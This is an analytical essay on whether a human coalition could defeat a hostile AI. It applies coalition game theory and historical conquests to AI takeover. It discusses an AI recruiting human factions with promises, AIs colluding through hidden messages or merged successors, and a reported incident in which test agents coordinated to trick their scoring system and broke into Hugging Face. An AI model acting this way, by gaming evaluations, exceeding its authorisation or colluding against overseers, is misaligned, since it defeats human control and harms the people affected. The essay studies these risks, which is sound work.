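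Defeatism is less clearly an obstacle when survival is at stake. Even a member who believes the AI is 100 times as strong should unite if victory is worth about 200 times what he would give up by uniting, and most people would give up a lot to raise their chance of survival by half a percentage point. But he may think that uniting would not raise the chance at all, or that losing would be less bad than dying.

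Park and Tegmark use digital artists as an example of complacency. In 2022, image generators were still fairly crude, and many artists thought the warnings about them were exaggerated. A year later, the generators had improved enough that many artists lost their income. Park and Tegmark also suggest that lawyers would be more willing to help artists with copyright cases if they realised that AI might replace lawyers too. They match all five causes with public statements by people in the AI industry, but acknowledge that the statements do not prove any intention to divide the opposition.

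The veto makes unity look harder than it might be, because one myopic member can stop everybody else. It also makes unity look easier by ruling out the free riding that keeps membership in Barrett's treaties small, since a member who refuses to contribute also loses the better chance of winning.

In all five cases, a member refuses to join the others. Nobody in the model wants to keep anyone out, because b is a shared benefit and a larger coalition is always more likely to win. If a single human bloc faces an AI as strong as all humans together, then under the rule for individual battles the bloc has a 50% chance of winning if it includes everyone and a 44% chance if it leaves out a fifth of human strength. Members who care only about b therefore have no reason to stop at a bare majority, or at any other size short of everyone, unless the burden of bringing in the last few outweighs the extra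 chance of winning.

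## Whether rivalry over the spoils would break a human coalition

Park and Tegmark's model leaves out spoils, but real victors would have something to divide. If humans defeated a unified AI, they would have to decide who gets its data centres and factories, who may build AI in future and who writes the rules for everyone else. This suggests an argument that a human coalition would fail:

1. Humans can beat a unified AI only if every major group takes part.
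2. Victory would bring spoils that the winners can divide.
3. A smaller coalition would leave more of the spoils for each member.
4. Nobody could enforce a promise to share them.
5. The groups will therefore exclude one another, and the AI will win.

### Why groups would keep a member they need

The argument contradicts itself, because if humans can win only with every group, a smaller coalition would lose and have no spoils to divide. The coalition of everyone is then the minimum winning coalition, as it was in the four-party parliament with a quota of 91, so the size principle gives nobody a reason to shrink it.

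Suppose five equally strong groups face the AI. If the AI loses, all five survive, which is worth 100 to each, and the groups in the winning coalition split spoils worth 50 equally. If the AI wins, every group gets nothing. When it takes all five to win, each gets 110 in a coalition of five and 0 in a coalition of four. When four are enough, those four can each get 112.5 instead of 110 by leaving the fifth out. They may well do so, but the AI still loses, and the fifth group still gets 100.

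A fifth member might also improve the others' chances without being essential. If five groups would win with probability 0.9 and four with probability 0.8, each of the four can expect 0.9 × 110 = 99 with the fifth and 0.8 × 112.5 = 90 without it. They would gain by excluding it only if the spoils were worth more than 500, which would mean that each group valued a one-fifth share of the spoils more than its own survival.

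An essential group can cause a different kind of trouble by refusing to join unless it gets most of the spoils. The other four would rather give it all 50 than lose. But if two groups demand 30 each, the 50 cannot cover both, and the coalition may lose time haggling. Both groups would die if the talks failed, so their threats to stay out are hard to believe. The members still want one another in the coalition and disagree only about terms.

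Anyone defending the argument has to explain why groups would lose a partner they need. They might not realise they need it, or they might be preparing to fight one another after the war. One group might also expect to do better on the AI's side.

### Excluding a member too early

Suppose five groups are certain to win, but four of them are unsure whether they need the fifth. If the four exclude it, each gains 2.5 if they still win but loses 110 if they don't. So they should exclude it only if they are about 98% sure that they can win without it. Riker expected poor information to make coalitions larger, and it should do so here, because excluding a group they need would hurt them far more than including one they don't.

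Overconfident groups might exclude the fifth anyway, but at least four of them would have to make the same mistake. If each group had a 10% chance of badly underestimating the AI, independently of the others, at least four would do so only about 0.05% of the time. Their mistakes might not be independent, though, because an AI that hid its strength could deceive all five at once. The chance would then be closer to 10%.

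In a scenario described on the blog Cold Takes, hostile AIs mostly behave themselves while companies run more and more copies of them, and they wait until they can act together. Scattered incidents do not persuade the world to stop using AI. Governments that judged the danger by those incidents would think they had more allies than they needed.

The groups could make the same mistake near the end of a war, when they have better reason to think they need fewer members. The victors over Napoleon were already quarrelling over territory while he was on Elba. It would be harder to tell whether an AI had lost. Cold Takes suggests that a large population of AIs could run in a fairly small space, or spread across several sites, including servers whose owners think the machines are doing ordinary work. Humans who had destroyed the AI's main data centre might start fighting over the spoils while copies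 of it survived elsewhere.

This version of the argument is consistent, but it requires the groups to be wrongly confident that they can win without a member. A little doubt would be enough to make them keep that member.

### Saving strength for the next conflict

A group may expect the others to turn on it after victory, as allies do in the alliance puzzle. It could then stay in the coalition but keep some of its forces out of the fighting.

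Suppose again that five groups win with probability 0.9 if they all commit fully, and that each group that holds back lowers this by 0.05. If one group alone holds back, its fresh forces let it take 20 of the spoils instead of 10. If the other four hold back and it does not, it gets no spoils. With survival worth 100, its expected payoffs are:

| The group's choice | The other four commit fully | The other four hold back |
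|---|---|---|
| Commit fully | 99 | 70 |
| Hold back | 102 | 71.5 |

The group does better by holding back in both cases. If all five reason this way, their chance of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.65, and each can expect 71.5 instead of 99. Rivalry over the spoils has then done a lot of damage even though nobody has excluded anyone.

The result changes if survival is worth more relative to the spoils. When survival is worth 200, the group gets 189 by committing fully and 187 by holding back if the others commit, and 140 rather than 136.5 if the others hold back. A large enough common danger can therefore outweigh the temptation to save strength.

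But this works only if the groups do not threaten one another's survival. Suppose that a group without reserves has a 40% chance of being destroyed by its allies after the war, and that reserves would protect it completely. If it commits fully, it survives both conflicts with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it alone holds back, it survives with probability 0.85, so it will hold back however much it values survival.

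The Chinese alliance against Japan shows that such a rivalry can lead allies to fight each other before their common enemy is defeated. In January 1941, Nationalist troops attacked the Communists' New Fourth Army while Japan still occupied much of the country. Both parties continued to fight Japan, and full-scale civil war between them resumed in 1946. The alliance survived, but it was weaker than the parties' combined strength would suggest, and other countries did much to defeat Japan. A coalition of all humans against an AI would have no outsiders to make up for that kind of weakness.

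Holding back seems a more realistic danger than exclusion during the war, because groups can do it quietly and without anyone else's agreement. An assurance that no member will attack another afterwards would reduce this danger most. An agreement on how to share the spoils would help less, since a group that fears destruction has little use for a promised share.

### The AI as a possible partner

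Now suppose the AI can make deals instead of being only an opponent. It has 40% of all strength, each of the five human groups has 12%, and a coalition needs more than half to win. The human groups can win without the AI only if all five join, which gives them 60%, because any four have only 48%. The AI needs just one human group, since together they have 52%. Game theorists call this an apex game.

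The humans therefore need every group to win, so any one group can give the AI victory by changing sides. The claim that humans need everyone ruled out exclusion earlier, but it also makes defection as dangerous as it could be.

The AI and one human group form the minimum winning coalition, measured by strength. If they shared the spoils of 50 in proportion to strength, the human partner would get about 11.5, compared with 10 in the coalition of all five human groups. The AI could even offer all 50 to whichever group joined it. The humans could match that offer for one group but not for all five, which would take 250. A coalition that cannot lose a single member is hard to defend against such offers, as a bare majority was in Groseclose and Snyder's model.

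These figures leave out the value a human group places on survival. With that included, staying in the human coalition, which has a 0.9 chance of victory, has an expected value of 99. Suppose the AI promises a group survival and all the spoils, together worth 150, but would kill the group if it broke its promise. The group should accept only if it thinks the AI is at least 66% likely to keep its word.

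That threshold falls if the group doubts its human allies. If it thinks there is an even chance that another group will join the AI first, leaving it with nothing, staying is worth 49.5, so the AI's promise needs to be only 33% credible. As in a bank run, a group may defect because it expects others to, even if all five would have preferred to stay together.

A wider margin of strength makes this much less likely. If the AI had 30% and each human group 14%, any four human groups could still win with 56%. The AI would need two partners, and each would have to trust the other as well as the AI. The humans therefore have a self-interested reason to keep members they do not need to win, because those members protect the coalition against defection.

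### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three conquests in which small forces relied on local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. For the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army or less.

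Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state at odds with the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans fought him when he first arrived, then joined him, and they sheltered his army after it fled Tenochtitlán with heavy losses in 1520. According to Spanish chroniclers, Aztec envoys then proposed an alliance against the Spanish, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept. Tlaxcala stayed with Cortés, choosing a foreign partner over a coalition of local states that might then have defeated him.

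Spanish accounts of such decisions call for caution. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that these accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the local population as exotic and childlike. A story in which the Tlaxcalans freely chose Spain suited both the conquerors and later Tlaxcalans, who cited their ancestors' loyalty when they asked the Spanish Crown for favours.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region, violating treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala lost its independence, but it fared better than this suggests. It kept its own local government under Spanish rule, and in 1591 the Spanish recruited about 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle the northern frontier, exempting them from tribute and allowing them to ride horses. The Spanish were few and had more territory to conquer, so they still had uses for an ally.

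The Inca ruler Manco was less fortunate. Francisco Pizarro had arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and taken the emperor hostage, and the Spanish later ruled through Manco as a puppet while they put down rebellions. Manco then escaped and rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and his followers drifted away. By the time he changed sides, the Spanish were too well established for him to drive them out.

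These cases are some evidence that people with an old enemy nearby may prefer to ally with a stranger rather than with that enemy. They do not show that conquest through allies usually works, because Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, chose them because the conquerors succeeded. One of his readers objected that smallpox and other diseases explain the American conquests better than technology or diplomacy does. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Even so, an epidemic during a war makes it hard to tell how much the alliances contributed.

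### Whether an AI could keep its word

A faction that joined an AI might be discarded after victory if it were no longer useful. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest player could expel any single partner once the others had gone, and an AI with 40% of all strength could do the same to a partner with 12%. The Spanish needed Tlaxcalan soldiers for decades, but an AI that could copy itself and build its own robots might need human help only briefly.

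An AI might keep its promise anyway. If it controlled most of the world's resources, it could make a faction rich with a very small share of them. Cold Takes lists genuine promises of better treatment later, along with deception and blackmail, among the ways AIs might recruit human allies. But the faction can't rely on a promise just because it would be easy to keep. The AI also needs a reason to keep it. It might want to recruit more humans, who would see how it had treated the first ones, but that reason disappears once it has recruited everyone it needs.

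The faction could demand a hostage, such as control of the power stations that supply the AI, but this would protect the faction only until the AI had built others. It could also ask the AI to prove that its code commits it to the bargain. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that humans could not check such a proof, because if they knew how to tell from a system's code what it values, they could have built one that shared their values. A superintelligent AI could offer to teach them how, but it could also convince them of something false.

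All this suggests that a well-informed faction should refuse, but a faction might not know it was choosing. Kokotajlo suggests imagining humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, instead of humans fighting robots. The side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers. Its leaders would have thought of the AI as a tool in an ordinary human conflict, so they would never have asked whether it was likely to keep a promise. Cold Takes similarly imagines people who rent servers or manufacture robots for AIs without understanding what the equipment is for.

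Of the three versions of the argument, this one is the most dangerous to a coalition of everyone. Only one group has to defect, and rivalry with other humans gives each group a reason to accept help from an AI. A group may defect to defeat its human rivals, even if it doesn't want a larger share of the spoils from defeating the AI.

### Whether AIs would unite

The examples treat the AI as a single player, but several companies and countries are building AI systems. If those systems wanted different things, they would face the same problem as humans, and people might be able to play them off against one another.

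*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that rivalry over the spoils would not stop several superintelligent AIs from allying against humans, even if their goals conflicted with one another as well as with those of humans. Better reasoners would reason more alike, so each AI could predict what the others would do and rely on them to cooperate without discussing it. The AIs could also inspect one another's code, build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand over all their resources to it. They could then divide the spoils without having to trust one another's promises after victory. They might also hide messages in ordinary text that only another superintelligent system could detect.

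The essay presents these ideas as plausible but unnecessary. Its main argument is that AIs could communicate with one another much faster and in more detail than they could with humans. Suppose a tribe offers to help one of two colonial powers against the other. The two powers talk many times between the tribe's meetings with its chosen partner. That partner uses the tribe's offer to bargain with its rival, the rival makes a better offer, and the powers end up dividing the territory between them.

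The essay adds that AIs would not want to increase the number of parties sharing the gains. This is Riker's argument with humans as the unnecessary members, but it also applies among the AIs. If the three strongest AIs could win without a fourth, they would have a reason to exclude it, which would give the fourth a reason to approach humans. The merged successor would prevent this only if the agreement included every AI. AIs that could bind themselves might use that ability to exclude weaker ones more safely, as P and Q could have done to R.

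One reader objected that the history of colonisation contradicts the example, because European powers competed fiercely for territory and indigenous peoples allied with one side or the other. The essay's author asked how often this had left the colonised better off, especially when they tried to play both sides. The reader replied that outcomes varied a great deal, without claiming that the colonised had generally benefited. The reader thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot partly because of whom they had allied with, though doing better than the Pequot is a low standard.

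The same reader expected AIs that partly share human values to side with humans. Other AIs might then form a rival alliance out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Whether having the partly aligned AIs as allies would help humans depends on how strong those AIs were, but their strength would at least add to the humans' own.

Disunity among AIs would not necessarily save humans, however. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors, yet both conquests succeeded. Cold Takes also doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would create a balance of power, because if AIs were willing to coordinate against humans, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. It estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing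 power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. But this argument assumes that AIs would be willing to coordinate and does not show that they would be.

### What the Hugging Face agents did

The best available evidence about unauthorised cooperation between AI systems comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model that can take actions on a computer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

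OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they worked together on ways to trick the automatic scoring system. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% joined quickly, although they recognised that the attack was outside their instructions.

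The agents also developed ways to organise themselves. One gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents could ask others to pause or veto a plan. After a case of mistaken identity and concern about impersonation, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The agents did not always coordinate well. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Others complained that someone had overwritten shared work.

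The incident suggests that AI systems can cooperate on this scale without being instructed to. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot. The incident also weakens another objection to the idea that AIs would conspire, that developers can run them as services that forget each request after answering it, because the message board preserved what agents had learned even after those agents stopped running.

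But the incident is weak evidence about whether rival AIs would unite, because it didn't require systems from competing developers, with conflicting goals, to trust one another. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour.

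The agents also had very little to divide. A trick that fooled the scoring system for every task would have benefited them all, so they had no reason to keep the group small, and each newcomer could add to the research. When helping conflicted with an agent's own task, the results were mixed. The agent that first proposed a trap to collect information about the scoring system removed its own trap before finishing because it judged the risk of failing its task too high.

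At least one agent refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the agent's conclusion that the activity was malicious. Even copies of similar models with similar tasks did not all act together, though too few refused to make a practical difference to the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also warn that they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and that these systems made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than any judgement about the agents' loyalty to the group.

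### Who is cooperating so far

Humans have made some attempts to cooperate on dangerous AI, but none comes close to a coalition of everyone. The most important attempt is between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two match closely, except that the United States calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

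The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he said there should be "no illusions" about their differences, and that their interests would not always coincide.

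The United States and China only partly meet William Downs's definition of a coalition. They have arranged to keep in touch and agree on some of the dangers, but they have not pooled any computers or soldiers, and neither has promised to stop building more powerful systems. The arrangement also leaves out every other government, even though an AI could attack from one of those countries or find a partner in one.

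The size principle does not explain this very well, because warnings and testing methods are mostly shared benefits, and the two governments would lose little by giving them to others. Rivalry over spoils seems to limit what members will commit to more than it limits the number of members. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a position the two countries cannot both hold.

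Rivals would have to do far more in the union that *The Coalition* proposes, because they would have to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Another idea is to begin with a few willing countries, perhaps in Europe, and let any other country join. Open membership would reassure outsiders that the founders did not intend to exclude them, but it would not make them join. A country might still prefer to let others carry the burden, and the founders could stop admitting members once they felt strong enough.

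Supporters of this approach have suggested putting most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few shared facilities and giving each member a way to shut them down. That would make promises easier to enforce, because a member who faced expulsion could retaliate. But an AI would then need to deceive or recruit only one member to switch off computers that all the others depended on for their defence. Requiring two or three members to agree before a shutdown would reduce that risk but give a single member less protection against the rest.
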